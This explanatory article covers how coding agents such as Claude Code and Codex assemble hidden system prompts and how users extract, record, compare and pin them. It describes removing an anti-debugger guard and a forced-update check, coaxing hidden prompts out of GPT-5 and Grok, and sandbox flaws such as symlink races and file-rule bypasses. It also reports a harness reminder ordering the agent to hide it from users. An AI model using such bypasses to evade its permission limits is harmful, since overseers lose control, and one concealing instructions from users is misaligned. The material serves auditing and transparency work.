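# Pinning and auditing AI coding agents: versions, system prompts and control of the harness

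## What is a coding agent's harness, and who controls its parts?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project through a surrounding program called the harness. The harness assembles the model's instructions, gives it tools to read and edit files and run commands, executes its tool calls, and manages the conversation. Examples of coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's open-source Codex CLI, and independent open-source agents such as pi. Raschka notes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that, strictly speaking, the agent is the decision loop that the model drives and the harness is the software that supports it, but he uses the two terms more or less interchangeably for simplicity.

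Vendors revise their harnesses continually. Piebald (2026), the maker of a developer tool, extracts Claude Code's prompts from each release, and by 17 April 2026 its changelog covered 157 versions. A new version can change how the agent works while the model stays the same, and a vendor can change some things from its servers without releasing a new version. Some users therefore freeze their version, inspect what it sends to the model, rewrite its prompts or replace the harness altogether. How well these measures work depends on which part of the system changed.

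### One request, from the keyboard to the model and back

If a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, the agent will probably run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The model can only output text, so the harness runs the tests and searches, reads and edits the files.

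The client is the part of the harness that runs on the programmer's machine. When the programmer presses enter, the client combines the message with the system prompt, the tool definitions, the project's instruction file, the conversation so far and any files in context. It sends all of this as a single request, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains. A server splits the text into tokens, short pieces that each correspond to a number. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Some of the new tokens are reasoning and some are text for the programmer. Others form a tool call, a structured block that names a tool such as Read or Edit and gives its arguments. The client parses the tool call and carries it out.

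The result then goes back to the model. Bolin (2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The client appends the tool's output to everything it sent before, sends the longer text, and repeats this until the model replies to the user without calling another tool. Codex's requests are stateless, so each one contains the whole conversation. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the server reuse computation from the previous call. The harness's standing instructions are part of every prompt, so the model receives them many times within a single repair.

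The programmer's words make up very little of this text. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* uses representative figures to describe a session in which the request to fix an authentication bug takes 45 tokens. By then, Claude Code has loaded about 7,850 tokens, including 4,200 for the system prompt and 1,800 for the project's instruction file. None of that appears in the terminal. When the agent later reads a 2,400-token source file, the programmer sees one line with the file's name.

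### What the harness adds

The system prompt is the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model before the user's messages. Coding agents usually start every conversation with one and do not show it to the user, as the developer Simon Willison notes. Codex reads it from a file if the user has named one in the configuration. Otherwise it uses the chosen model's base instructions from its model catalogue, a list of models and their settings.

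Every tool comes with a tool description, which explains what the tool does and when to use it. Breunig (2026), in *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt*, counted about 50 tools in Claude Code after Anthropic accidentally leaked the program's source code. Tool descriptions can also include policy. For example, Claude Code's built-in instructions for commits and pull requests are in the description of Bash, the tool that runs shell commands. They therefore reach the model even when a user has replaced the entire system prompt, according to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*.

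During a session, the harness also inserts further instructions or notes, called system reminders, into the conversation. Hodgson (2025), in *Same Model, Different Results*, routed Claude Code's traffic through a local logging server and found several. One was a suggestion to use the to-do list tool, with an order never to mention the reminder to the user. Another was a note that the user or a code-checking tool had modified a file, with an instruction not to undo the change. A reminder may also be why the agent adds a Co-Authored-By line to each commit.

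Users also write instructions. Claude Code looks for conventions and build commands in files named CLAUDE.md, and can instead read AGENTS.md, the equivalent for other agents. Anthropic says the client loads this text as a user message after the system prompt. The client adds an introductory line to the effect that these instructions override default behaviour.

The request can also include a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic trained its models to respond to this setting, and at higher levels they also read more files, verify more and go further before checking back with the user. If a request sets no level, Anthropic's API uses the model's default.

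### Why Claude Code has no single prompt

Claude Code's client selects and completes separate strings of prompt text at run time, so there is no single text that a user could print out as its system prompt. The strings are all stored in one very large compressed JavaScript file. Piebald's list from April 2026 has more than 110 of them, and Piebald's later copy has more than 500. Some are optional parts of the main prompt. Others are tool descriptions, instructions for subagents (helper agents with their own conversations), or prompts for chores such as naming a session or summarising a long one.

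According to Breunig's inventory of the leaked code, every session gets an introduction, ground rules and guidance on risky actions. A section on language appears only if the user has set a preferred language, and a snapshot of recent commits appears only if the project is a git repository. The version for Anthropic's employees included the advice that "you're writing for a person, not logging to a console", while the version for outside users included the instruction "Be extra concise."

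*Claude Code System Prompt* (Hodgson, 2025) reproduces a complete prompt from 9 December 2025 that is visibly assembled from different parts. "Only use emojis if the user explicitly requests it" is a fixed style rule. The environment block is a template with slots for the working directory, platform and date. A later section begins "You are running inside a VSCode native extension environment" and applies only in that editor. Parts combined this way can contradict each other. Under the prompt's general instructions, the model should refer to code by file path and line number, but under the VS Code section it must use clickable links.

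The text has changed a good deal since then. Claude Code now sends the environment details in the conversation instead of the system prompt. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Because the full prompt remains in the client, the same version of Claude Code can send a long system prompt to one model and a short one to another.

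### Why the wording matters

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input into predictions, and a request doesn't change them. But the predictions depend on the request, and every tool call is predicted text. Editing one sentence in a prompt can therefore change what the agent does to a project, even though the model is the same.

In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent should investigate and propose a plan without touching the code. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, found that the tools for writing files were still there, although he had assumed that the harness made the tools read-only. Plan mode mainly relied on a short inserted prompt, with recurring reminders, to keep the agent from editing.

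Hodgson cites Anthropic's report on its Sonnet 4.5 model, which covers two safeguards in Claude Code against requests to work on malicious software. One is a reminder, attached to each file the agent reads, to consider whether the file is malicious. In some scenarios, the safeguards together raised the refusal rate from about 52% to about 96%. The figures do not separate the effects of the two.

In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, Breunig (2026) compared two whole system prompts, Claude Code's own and Codex's, by running each in the Claude Code harness with the model Opus 4.5. Both agents received the same subset of programming problems from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The agent with the Codex prompt read the documentation first and then implemented once, while the agent with the Claude prompt tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. Breunig concludes that the system prompt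 determines whether an agent performs as well as its model allows. But both agents solved every problem, so this test supports only the narrower claim that the prompt shapes how an agent works.

Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after removing most of the system prompt for its newer models. The old prompt included a rule to "default to writing no comments", while the new one has an instruction to match the comment density of the surrounding code. A user would notice that difference in the files even if the code passed tests equally often. An ablation, which removes a single element such as one line and measures the effect, could show which sentences still mattered, but Anthropic published only the overall result.

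The harness can affect success too. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two configurations of one harness, using the same model, on three coding benchmarks and reports different success rates. The experimental configuration shortened old tool results as the conversation filled up and reacted to repeated or stalled work, so the configurations differed in more than wording.

### Who can change what

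The parts of a coding agent fall into layers under different control.

| Layer | Who can change it | Can the user see it? | Does a change require a new client version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and serving: the model and the servers that run it | The vendor | No, apart from the model's name | No |
| Vendor-side settings: feature flags, A/B tests, server defaults | The vendor | Seldom directly; some effects show in a recorded request | No |
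| The client and its prompts, including tool descriptions and reminders | The vendor, through releases; the user, through patching or official options | Not in the terminal; yes in recorded requests or extracted text, and in Codex's public source code | Yes, for new code or new built-in text |
| Organisation settings: managed settings and company-wide instructions | The organisation's administrators | Partly; company-wide instructions can sit in a file on the user's machine | No |
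| User and project files, and choices such as effort | The user and the project's team | Yes | No |

A feature flag is a setting that the client fetches from a server to switch behaviour already built into the client. An A/B test gives different users different variants and compares the results. Vendors can use either to make two copies of the same version behave differently. Claude Code fetches flags only in some sessions. Anthropic's documentation lists Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude models, among the places where it does not fetch them.

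Releases change the client layer and can alter the tools as well as the prompts. For example, Claude Code 2.0 dropped a 70-line tool for batch edits (*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, 2025).

Managed settings are configuration that an organisation imposes on its members' clients. They take precedence over personal and project settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*. By contrast, the client joins a company-wide CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic lists first in the loading order, to the user's and the project's instruction files without deleting anything. If the company's and the project's files disagree, the model receives both instructions.

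### Pinning, patching and auditing

Pinning means keeping a chosen client version installed and preventing automatic updates. This keeps the client's code and built-in text unchanged, but the vendor can still change the model, servers and flags, and the team can still edit CLAUDE.md.

Patching means editing the installed client, here mainly to change its prompts. For example, tweakcc presents Claude Code's prompt fragments as separate text files and writes the user's edits back into the program. It also has to handle conflicts when a new release from Anthropic changes a fragment the user has edited. Some prompt changes don't need a patch, because Claude Code has start-up options for replacing the system prompt or adding to it, and Codex accepts an instructions file. These official options leave other built-in text in place, such as the commit rules in the Bash tool's description.

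Auditing means inspecting the instructions that the harness contains and sends. An auditor can extract text from the client, which yields every fragment the client might use, or capture its requests, which shows what it sent in a particular session. Auditing covers the client's prompts and the organisation, project and user files, and it can expose a flag that alters the text. It does not cover text controlled by the vendor's server. Bolin explains that in Codex the client determines the tools and the instructions, but OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message, which has the highest priority in the prompt. A recording of the client's outgoing requests does not contain that message.

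## How can users see the instructions their agent sends to the model?

Claude Code does not show its system prompt in the terminal, but the client stores the built-in text on the user's machine and sends its requests from there. Users can read the stored text, record outgoing requests, or compare either across versions. They can also ask the model what its instructions are.

| Method | What the user gets | What it can miss or get wrong |
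|---|---|---|
| Reading the installed program | The exact wording of the built-in fragments | Which fragments a session uses, and what the client fills in |
| Capturing requests | Everything the client sent in one session | Text for other models, settings and situations; text the server adds |
| Comparing versions | Differences between releases | Moved text can look deleted, and the reason for a change is a guess |
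| Asking the model | Sometimes text that no other method reaches | The model may refuse, leave things out or make things up |

### Reading the installed program

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. For over a year, the package included a large JavaScript file that contained the prompts. The file was minified, with shortened names and no line breaks, but the prompts were still readable English. A user could reformat the file with a standard tool and search it for a phrase.

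Reading the instructions in the program's files became harder on 17 April 2026. From version 2.1.113, the command-line program starts a native binary, a file built for one type of computer, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*. Users can still get the text out with extraction tools, but a text editor is no longer enough.

The client selects prompt fragments at run time, so finding a sentence in the program doesn't show that it reached the model. For example, Piebald's April 2026 list includes notes on Windows PowerShell 5.1, which are of no use in a session on a Mac.

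### Recording requests with claude-trace

In *cchistory*, Mario Zechner (2025) explains how he built claude-trace, a tool that records every request Claude Code makes and every response it receives. Zechner, who also wrote the agent pi, used Claude Code heavily and had noticed that its tool use became more or less efficient as Anthropic changed the prompts. He wanted to know why.

He first reformatted the JavaScript file and deleted a function that guarded against debuggers, the programs developers use to pause software and inspect it. With a debugger attached, he found that Claude Code sent its messages through Anthropic's standard software library, which used `fetch`, JavaScript's usual function for web requests. claude-trace therefore injects code that replaces `fetch` with its own version, which passes each request on and also writes the request and response to a file. claude-trace then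 uses that file to build a web page where the user can read the whole conversation.

Claude Code saves conversations in a `.claude` folder in the user's home directory. Those files were not enough for Zechner's purpose because they leave out the system prompt, the tool definitions, and the client's side requests to Haiku, Anthropic's small model. Haiku wrote the whimsical messages shown while the user waits, generated conversation titles, and checked shell commands for hidden instructions.

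Users can approve a type of command in advance, such as `git diff`, which lists changes to the code. In the command check, the client sent each command to Haiku before running it, along with a set of rules, and asked which type it belonged to. For a plain `git diff`, Haiku should return those two words. If the `git diff` contains a second command that posts a file of secrets to a website, Haiku should return a warning, and the client then asks the user for confirmation. An audit of the main system prompt alone would miss the rules in this side request, which affected what the agent could do without asking.

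Zechner notes that "informed people" would have used a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the client and the server. Because the traffic is encrypted, the user has to make the client trust the proxy or send its requests to a local address. A proxy runs outside the client, so it does not depend on how Anthropic packages the client.

In the Chinese-language analysis *抓包逆向分析智能体运行时*, coolbeevip used the proxy mitmproxy to capture a Claude Code session on a Mac. The first request asked only for a session title of three to seven words and offered the model no tools. Its system prompt had separate blocks for billing details, a line identifying the product, and the instructions for writing titles. A user who saved only this request would have the prompt for writing titles, not the one used for the user's task. Two people who measure the same prompt can also get different lengths if only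 one of them counts the billing block.

### Comparing versions with cchistory

claude-trace only shows the version that the user is running. In August 2025 Zechner built a second tool, cchistory, to apply it to old versions as well. It works in five steps:

1. Download a release from npm, starting with 1.0.0.
2. Remove the function that makes an outdated client exit at start-up.
3. Run the client under claude-trace with the message "hello", which produces a single request and response.
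4. Save the system prompt, the tool definitions and anything the client added to the user's first message in a text file.
5. Compare the files for any two versions line by line.

Minification can give the function a different name in each release, so for the second step cchistory searches for the error message, which begins "It looks like your version of Claude Code". It then goes back to the nearest preceding word "function", matches the curly brackets to find where the function ends, and deletes the function.

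Zechner considered searching each package for its prompts instead, but decided against it because the stored text is full of gaps that the program fills only while it runs.

Zechner found changes throughout the request between version 1.0.0 and version 1.0.67, the latest at the time. In 1.0.0, the system prompt had an instruction to explain what any non-trivial shell command does and why the agent is running it, especially if it would change the user's system. Anthropic later dropped this instruction, and Zechner suggests the company may have wanted fewer requests to its overloaded servers. Anthropic also dropped an instruction to clean up files created for testing or debugging. Zechner supposes the agent had been deleting things it shouldn't have.

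The description of Grep, the tool for searching inside files, used to recommend running the search program `rg` through the shell to count matches. The new description forbids running `grep` or `rg` through the shell at all. This helped Zechner, whose agent kept running into a faulty shortcut for `grep` on his computer, and he reports that the situation "improved vastly". But he also repaired the shortcut, so it is unclear how much the new wording contributed.

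cchistory's recordings can differ from what a programmer's own agent sends. Version 1.0.0 of Claude Code put a listing of the project's files into the system prompt, which Anthropic later removed. cchistory recorded a listing of its own temporary folder, which contained the unpacked Claude Code package, so a programmer working on a real project would have sent a different list. The recordings also miss the system reminders that the client adds when the model reads a file or runs a command, because cchistory's "Hello" gives the model no reason to do either.

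### Piebald's archive

Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* uses a script to extract the prompts from each npm release without running the client, usually within minutes of the release. Each prompt gets its own file, with its length in tokens, and a changelog lists what changed. On 22 June 2026 the archive contained 515 prompts from version 2.1.186, and the changelog covered 216 versions, 59 more than in mid-April, or nearly one more a day.

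Piebald's list of prompts has grown faster than Claude Code itself, because Piebald keeps finding text it had missed. It added about 40 system reminders at once in January and expanded the list from 350 prompts to 515 on 12 June. The lengths of individual prompts are a better guide to change. The security monitor, for example, is a pair of prompts for a model that reviews the agent's actions for signs of manipulation or accidental damage. Together they grew from 6,624 tokens in April to 16,651 in June.

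Piebald guarantees that the extracted strings are exactly the ones Claude Code uses, and estimates that filled-in values change a session's token counts by no more than about 20. The guarantee about wording is reasonable, since the text comes straight from the program. But the archive also includes text that most sessions would never need, such as a 7,777-token guide to using Anthropic's API from C#. Three of the prompts for the `/code-review` command have a listed length of zero, even though their descriptions include several rounds of searching and a verification step. The client probably assembles these three from other fragments, which extraction alone can't do.

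Differences between versions also need careful interpretation. ClaudeCodeLog's *claude code changelog*, a similar project that also extracts feature flags, warns that prompt files can be renamed, split or merged between releases, and that some are near-duplicates. It recommends checking the raw text before drawing strong conclusions from the statistics.

Comparing two versions of a system prompt can mislead a reader who looks only at the deleted lines. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* reports that the prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 between versions 1.x and 2.0. One deleted line told the model never to commit changes unless the user explicitly asked. Version 2.0 keeps that rule in a new, longer list of git safety rules, but the deletions alone would suggest that Anthropic had dropped it.

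It is even harder to establish why an instruction changed. Version 2.0 also removed a rule against adding comments to code, and the article suggests that training had probably made such workarounds unnecessary. But Piebald's list again included an instruction to avoid comments by April 2026, so any fix from training in 2025 did not last. Anthropic explains in its July post that older models often wrote incorrect comments without such a rule.

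### Did Anthropic cut the system prompt by 80%?

In July 2026, reported measurements of Claude Code's requests seemed to conflict with Anthropic's account of them. Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, had said the company cut the system prompt by 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes him linking the cut to the Fable 5 class of models, which "want a smaller system prompt".

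Shihipar and a colleague, Cat Wu, gave more detail in a conference interview early that month, transcribed in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Shihipar said the cut also applied to Opus 4.8. Wu said Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model. Only the most advanced models have the "80% token decrease", while older ones still get the full prompt. In Anthropic's announcement of 24 July, Shihipar put the figure at "over 80%".

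An engineer who captured Claude Code's requests reportedly got the following lengths:

| Model | System prompt, in characters | Change from the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15,225 | |
| Opus 4.8 | 4,467 | 71% shorter |
| Opus 5 | 7,694 | 72% longer |

By these figures, Anthropic cut the prompt substantially for Opus 4.8, but by less than 80%. It then put a good deal of text back for Opus 5, whose prompt is about half as long as Opus 4.7's.

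Wu spoke of tokens and the engineer counted characters, but this difference probably explains little of the gap. If the Opus 4.8 prompt were 71% shorter in characters and 80% shorter in tokens, each token would have to cover about 47% more characters than before. Two sets of English instructions are unlikely to differ that much.

A different starting point is more plausible. If 4,467 characters remained after an 80% cut, the original prompt had about 22,300. If 7,694 remained, it had about 38,500. Both are longer than the 15,225 characters that the engineer reportedly measured for Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have started from an older, longer prompt, or included text that the engineer left out. Shihipar's post does not specify the unit, the version or the parts of the request behind the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

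Some of the missing text was moved elsewhere. Anthropic put its guidance on code review and verification into skills, which are sets of instructions that the agent loads when it needs them. It also removed advice about tools from the system prompt where the tool descriptions could include it. The model now has to search for the full descriptions of some tools before using them. These changes shorten the system prompt, but the model may still receive the same guidance later in the session. To find out how much less text the model reads, a user would have to compare entire sessions.

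In 2025, Zechner could run each release once and treat the result as that version's prompt. According to Wu, the prompt now depends on the model as well as the version, so a fair comparison of two versions has to use the same model for both.

### What vendors publish

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat apps. Willison (2026) notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the archive goes back to Claude 3 in July 2024. The archive includes revisions made between model releases, such as an update to the Haiku 4.5 prompt in January 2026. Willison turns the published pages into a version history that shows what Anthropic added and removed each time.

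The archive does not cover Claude Code. In the July interview, Willison complained that he still had to run a proxy to read Claude Code's prompts, and argued that Anthropic should publish them because "they're the documentation". Wu promised to write down the request. As of 2 September, the prompts were still missing (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*).

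OpenAI develops Codex CLI in a public repository, where anyone can read the prompts without a proxy. Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* gives two examples from April 2026. Codex's base instructions for GPT-5.5 forbid the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The `/goal` command, which keeps Codex working until it reaches a goal or uses up its token budget, relies mainly on two prompt files that Codex inserts at the end of a turn. Mistral's coding agent Vibe is also open source and keeps its main prompts in separate text files.

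Unlike Piebald's archive, public source code lets a reader see the conditions under which the client inserts each piece of text. The code may still not exactly match what Codex sends in every session, because Codex can also fetch its model catalogue from OpenAI's servers.

Published prompts can also be out of date. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, published Grok's prompts on GitHub but updated them by hand. In July 2025 it blamed a series of antisemitic posts by Grok partly on an instruction about not being afraid to offend people. According to Willison, that instruction did not appear anywhere in the published history. A published prompt is therefore only the vendor's account of what it uses, and users can check it against a recording only if the text passes through their own machine.

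### What a recording leaves out

A captured request shows what one client sent from one account at one moment. A colleague with the same version may be in a different A/B test group or have different managed settings, and the vendor may change a feature flag an hour later. When cchistory ran the old version 1.0.0 in August 2025, any settings the client fetched from Anthropic's servers would have been those of August, not those the version's first users had.

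For an audit, users learn most from recording their own work. The recording should use their usual account, project and model, and a task that involves reading files and running commands, so that reminders and side requests also appear. Noting the version, model and date makes it possible to compare recordings later. Recordings can contain private code, and the requests that Zechner published also include identifiers for the user, account and session. Anyone who shares a recording should remove these first.

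Even a complete recording of the client's requests cannot show what happens after they leave the user's machine. After Anthropic shortened its rules on malicious code, Zechner found that Claude stopped refusing to modify his harmless files but still balked at changing a project's licence from MIT to GPL. He suspected that something on the server was responsible. The model's training could explain it equally well, and a recording cannot show which explanation is correct.

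In August 2025, Willison found clearer evidence of added text in OpenAI's GPT-5. He sent the model only the words "current date" through OpenAI's API, and it replied with the correct date. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French. A model cannot learn today's date from its training, so OpenAI's server must have supplied it along with Willison's text.

### Asking the model

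Asking the model may be the only way for users to see text that the server adds. Another developer, Tommy Hughes, got GPT-5 to output what looked like the rest of its hidden prompt, including a setting called "oververbosity" with a value of 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. Willison could not extract the text himself, but when he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity, it gave a value of about 3 out of 10. His question had included the word but not the number, so the match is fairly good evidence that the setting was real, but little evidence that the rest of the text was.

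The method also revealed gaps in Anthropic's published chat prompts. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentions a tool that lets Claude end abusive conversations, but when Willison asked the model about the tool, its reply described detailed rules for using it. According to the reply, the core prompt is followed by further blocks for whichever features are switched on, such as memory, web search and file creation. Anthropic had not published those blocks.

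Models can also give misleading answers about themselves. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt and got an error. When asked whether its instructions forbade it to reveal them, the model answered yes. Willison later added that a display fault may have caused the error, because the interface apparently could not show the formatting tags in the prompt. He also said Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and presented it as its own.

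When Willison intercepted Claude Code's system prompt in October 2025, he found an instruction to consult Anthropic's online documentation whenever a user asks what Claude Code can do. Its answer may therefore describe a different version from the one that is running.

Users of Claude Code can check a model's answers about its instructions against a recording of what the agent sent. For text on the server, they can only ask in several ways and compare the answers. Willison did this with ChatGPT's study mode, a tutoring feature that OpenAI built from custom instructions. Several approaches produced the same text, so he concluded he had probably found the real prompt.

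## What does freezing the version hold fixed, and what does it cost?

A recorded session shows how one version of the client behaved, and Claude Code soon replaces that version unless the user prevents it. Anthropic (2026) lists releases on seven of the twelve days from 30 October to 10 November. Pinning the version keeps the client's code and built-in text fixed, but not the model or the vendor's server-side settings.

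Some users pin a version because a newer one doesn't work with their other software. In August, FriendliAI (2026), a company that hosts AI models, told customers to go back to Claude Code 2.1.233 and turn off automatic updates. From version 2.1.234, Claude Code described its tools in a format that the company's servers did not support, so requests to every model failed.

### How to pin Claude Code

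A user can pin Claude Code in four steps, using options from Anthropic's setup guide:

1. Install a named version. The native installer accepts a version number such as 2.1.89. With npm, the user adds the number to the package name, as in `npm install -g @anthropic-ai/claude-code@2.1.233`.
2. Run `claude --version` to check the result.
3. Turn off updates by setting `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` or the stricter `DISABLE_UPDATES` to 1 in the settings file.
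4. Run `claude doctor`, which should list automatic updates as disabled.

Installing a named version does not by itself freeze it, because a native installation checks for updates when it starts and while it runs, downloads them in the background, and switches to the new version the next time it starts.

Several settings control updates, and their names are easy to confuse:

| Setting | What it does | What it still allows |
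|---|---|---|
| `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` | Stops background updates | Manual updates with `claude update` or `claude install` |
| `DISABLE_UPDATES` | Blocks manual updates as well | New versions that an organisation installs with its own tools |
| `autoUpdatesChannel`, set to `stable` | Keeps the client about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions | Regular updates, with a delay |
| `minimumVersion` | Prevents updates from installing an older version | Any newer version |
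| `requiredMinimumVersion` and `requiredMaximumVersion` | Stop the client from starting outside a range of versions | Any version within the range |

Claude Code does not update itself by default when installed through Homebrew, WinGet or a Linux package manager. On Linux, a routine system upgrade can still replace the installed version.

Users can also keep several versions side by side, for example to compare them on the same task. The native installer puts each version in its own file and uses a launcher to start the current one. If users replace the launcher with their own script, Claude Code still downloads updates but does not overwrite the script, so the script determines which version runs.

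### Version limits for an organisation

The two `required` settings arrived with version 2.1.163 in early June 2026, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026). They work only in managed settings. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, a client newer than the maximum exits at startup with a message to install an approved version. Background updates also skip versions above the maximum. An administrator can allow only one version by setting both limits to the same number.

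The version limits don't always apply. The client checks the minimum only at startup, so a session left open for weeks can continue on an old version. Clients older than 2.1.163 don't have the check. Claude Code ignores a value that is not a valid version number, so a typo can remove the limit.

The desktop app contains its own copy of Claude Code. When the app updates, that copy can be newer than the maximum allowed version, and local coding sessions in the app then fail to start. Administrators can turn off the app's updates, but the Microsoft Store still updates copies installed from it.

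An administrator also has to deliver the limits everywhere the agent runs. A settings file or device-management profile works on laptops. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, sessions on Anthropic's cloud machines read neither, so their limits must come from Anthropic's servers. A company's own build servers can read a settings file included in their disk image.

By default, Claude Code applies most settings only from the highest-ranked source, and settings from Anthropic's servers rank above local files. If a company sets a version limit in a local file, that limit may therefore stop applying when the company starts to deliver an unrelated policy from the server. The `/status` command lists the sources in use and any that the client skipped.

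### Pinning Codex

OpenAI also distributes Codex CLI through npm, so users can install a numbered release in the same way. In a configuration reference from the time of GPT-5.1, OpenAI says the `check_for_update_on_startup` setting can turn off the update check, but advises this only where an organisation manages updates centrally. The `model` and `model_reasoning_effort` settings select the model and effort level.

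Administrators can enforce a Codex policy through a `requirements.toml` file, the counterpart of Claude Code's managed settings in PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*. A company would probably use its own installation tools to keep a whole team on one version of Codex. Because Codex is open source, the company can also keep a copy of that version's source code.

### The same agent on laptops and in automated builds

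Suppose a team wants the same agent on its developers' laptops and in its automated builds, where a server runs the agent after each change to the code. The team chooses Claude Code 2.1.323 and the model Opus 5.5. It installs that version everywhere, turns off updates, and sets both version limits to 2.1.323. Two copies of the same version can still behave differently, so the team should also record the following:

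| What to record | Example | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Client version and checksum | 2.1.323, with one checksum for each type of computer | Someone may have altered or damaged the file |
| Exact model identifier and provider | `claude-opus-5-5` on Anthropic's API | A short name can select different models |
| Reasoning effort | `high` | A developer's saved level can differ from the build's |
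| Settings | Managed, project and user files, environment variables, command-line options | A variable or option on one machine can override a shared file |
| Project files | The git commit that contains CLAUDE.md | The laptops and the build can use different instructions |
| Extensions | Versions of plugins, skills and MCP servers, which give the agent extra tools | Their authors can change them while the client stays the same |

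A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. Anthropic publishes a list of checksums for each release and has cryptographically signed these lists since version 2.1.89. The team should verify the list's signature, then compare the listed checksum with its own file's. Mac laptops and Linux build servers use different files for the same version, so each file has its own checksum.

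The model needs an exact name because a short name can refer to different models on different providers. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, `sonnet` means Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's API but Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock. A team that used Anthropic's API on laptops and Bedrock in builds would get two models from one setting. Older clients also match short names to older models, so updating the client can change the model.

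Even an exact model name may not last in a developer's personal settings. For users who connect directly to Anthropic's API, Claude Code 2.1.257 replaced the saved name `claude-fable-5` with the short name `fable`, which selected Fable 5.1, but it left project and managed settings unchanged. In November, when Fable 5.2 came out, another update began changing saved choices of Fable 5.1 to `fable` too. So the team should keep the model name in project or managed settings.

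Project settings are also the better place to set reasoning effort. For Opus 5.5, the general `effortLevel` setting works in a project file but not in a developer's user settings. The `--effort` option overrides both for a single session, and an environment variable overrides that option, so the team should check whether the build server sets one.

Some builds run the agent through Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for using Claude Code from other programs. The SDK has its own version numbers, which the team should record too. Opus 5.5 requires version 0.3.280 or later of the TypeScript SDK, according to Anthropic's error guide.

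Builds can also save their results as JSON, a structured text format. The `modelUsage` field identifies the model that ran, so the team can compare it with the one it chose. Two runs that match in every recorded detail can still produce different code, because a model's output can vary for the same input.

### What ends a pin

A vendor can refuse to support old clients, as Anthropic did in 2025 with the startup check that Zechner had to remove. A user of the code editor Cursor describes the result in *Claude needs to update and doesn't work when I do*. Claude Code 1.0.22 would not start and required version 1.0.24 or higher. The newest version was 1.0.34, but the user still could not run Claude Code after updating.

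That check was in the client, and Anthropic's servers evidently still accepted requests from old versions without it. A vendor can also enforce a minimum version on its servers, where users cannot remove the check. Google does this for its coding agent Antigravity, according to Agentpedia's *antigravity version no longer supported fix*.

A pin also ends when the vendor retires the model. The client may still start, but the team can no longer run the combination it tested. Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* advises testing replacements well before the retirement date. Claude Code warns users about a scheduled retirement but omits the warning when a build runs it with JSON output, so teams that rely on builds need to check the retirement dates themselves.

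New models can require a newer client even if the old one still works:

| Model | Claude Code version needed |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.1.257 or later |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.1.280 or later |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2.1.284 or later |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.1.293 or later |

When a new model comes out, even the stable channel's client can be too old to support it. A user who wants the model then has to accept every change to the client since their last update. If the agent's behaviour changes afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the model or the client caused the change. When the new client still supports the old model, the user can tell the two causes apart by updating the client first and switching models later.

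### Old versions keep old security holes

Claude Code 2.1.251, released in August 2026, fixed several flaws in the limits on what the agent may read, write and run. Anthropic's changelog describes one involving symbolic links, files that redirect a program to another location. The file tools checked that a path was inside the approved folder and then opened it. If something replaced part of the path with a symbolic link after the check but before the tools opened the file, they could read or write outside the folder.

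Another flaw affected users who had forbidden the agent to read certain files. The search tools Grep and Glob did not apply those rules when they reached the files through a linked folder, so the agent could search a forbidden file of passwords. Claude Code also ran some shell commands without asking for approval, and it let a project's settings file turn on logging of the full contents of requests. That file comes with the project, so a stranger's repository could turn on the logging.

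An attacker would need a way to exploit these flaws, such as a malicious repository or plugin, and the changelog mentions no attacks. But the changelog is public, so anyone can learn the weaknesses of older versions from it. Customers who followed FriendliAI's advice and stayed on 2.1.233 did not get the fixes.

Choosing the first version with a fix may not be enough either. Before 2.1.251, a plugin's marketplace entry could load commands from outside the plugin's folder. Anthropic blocked such paths in that release, but until 2.1.257 the client checked only the path's text, so a symbolic link inside the plugin could still point outside the folder.

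Pinning can also weaken an organisation's own rules. Classmethod lists two permission fixes in 2.1.163, the release that introduced the version limits. Before that release, a command could get around a rule protecting the user's home folder by writing the folder as `$HOME` instead of `~/`, and Claude Code sometimes failed to apply the organisation's permission rules at all.

Users cannot install only the security fixes. The changelog for 2.1.251 has more than 60 entries, including changes to how the agent works. For example, the release changed the default model for some Enterprise customers to Opus 5 and gave each model its own saved effort level. Someone who had pinned a version to keep the agent's behaviour stable would have had to accept these changes or override them.

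### New versions can bring new harm

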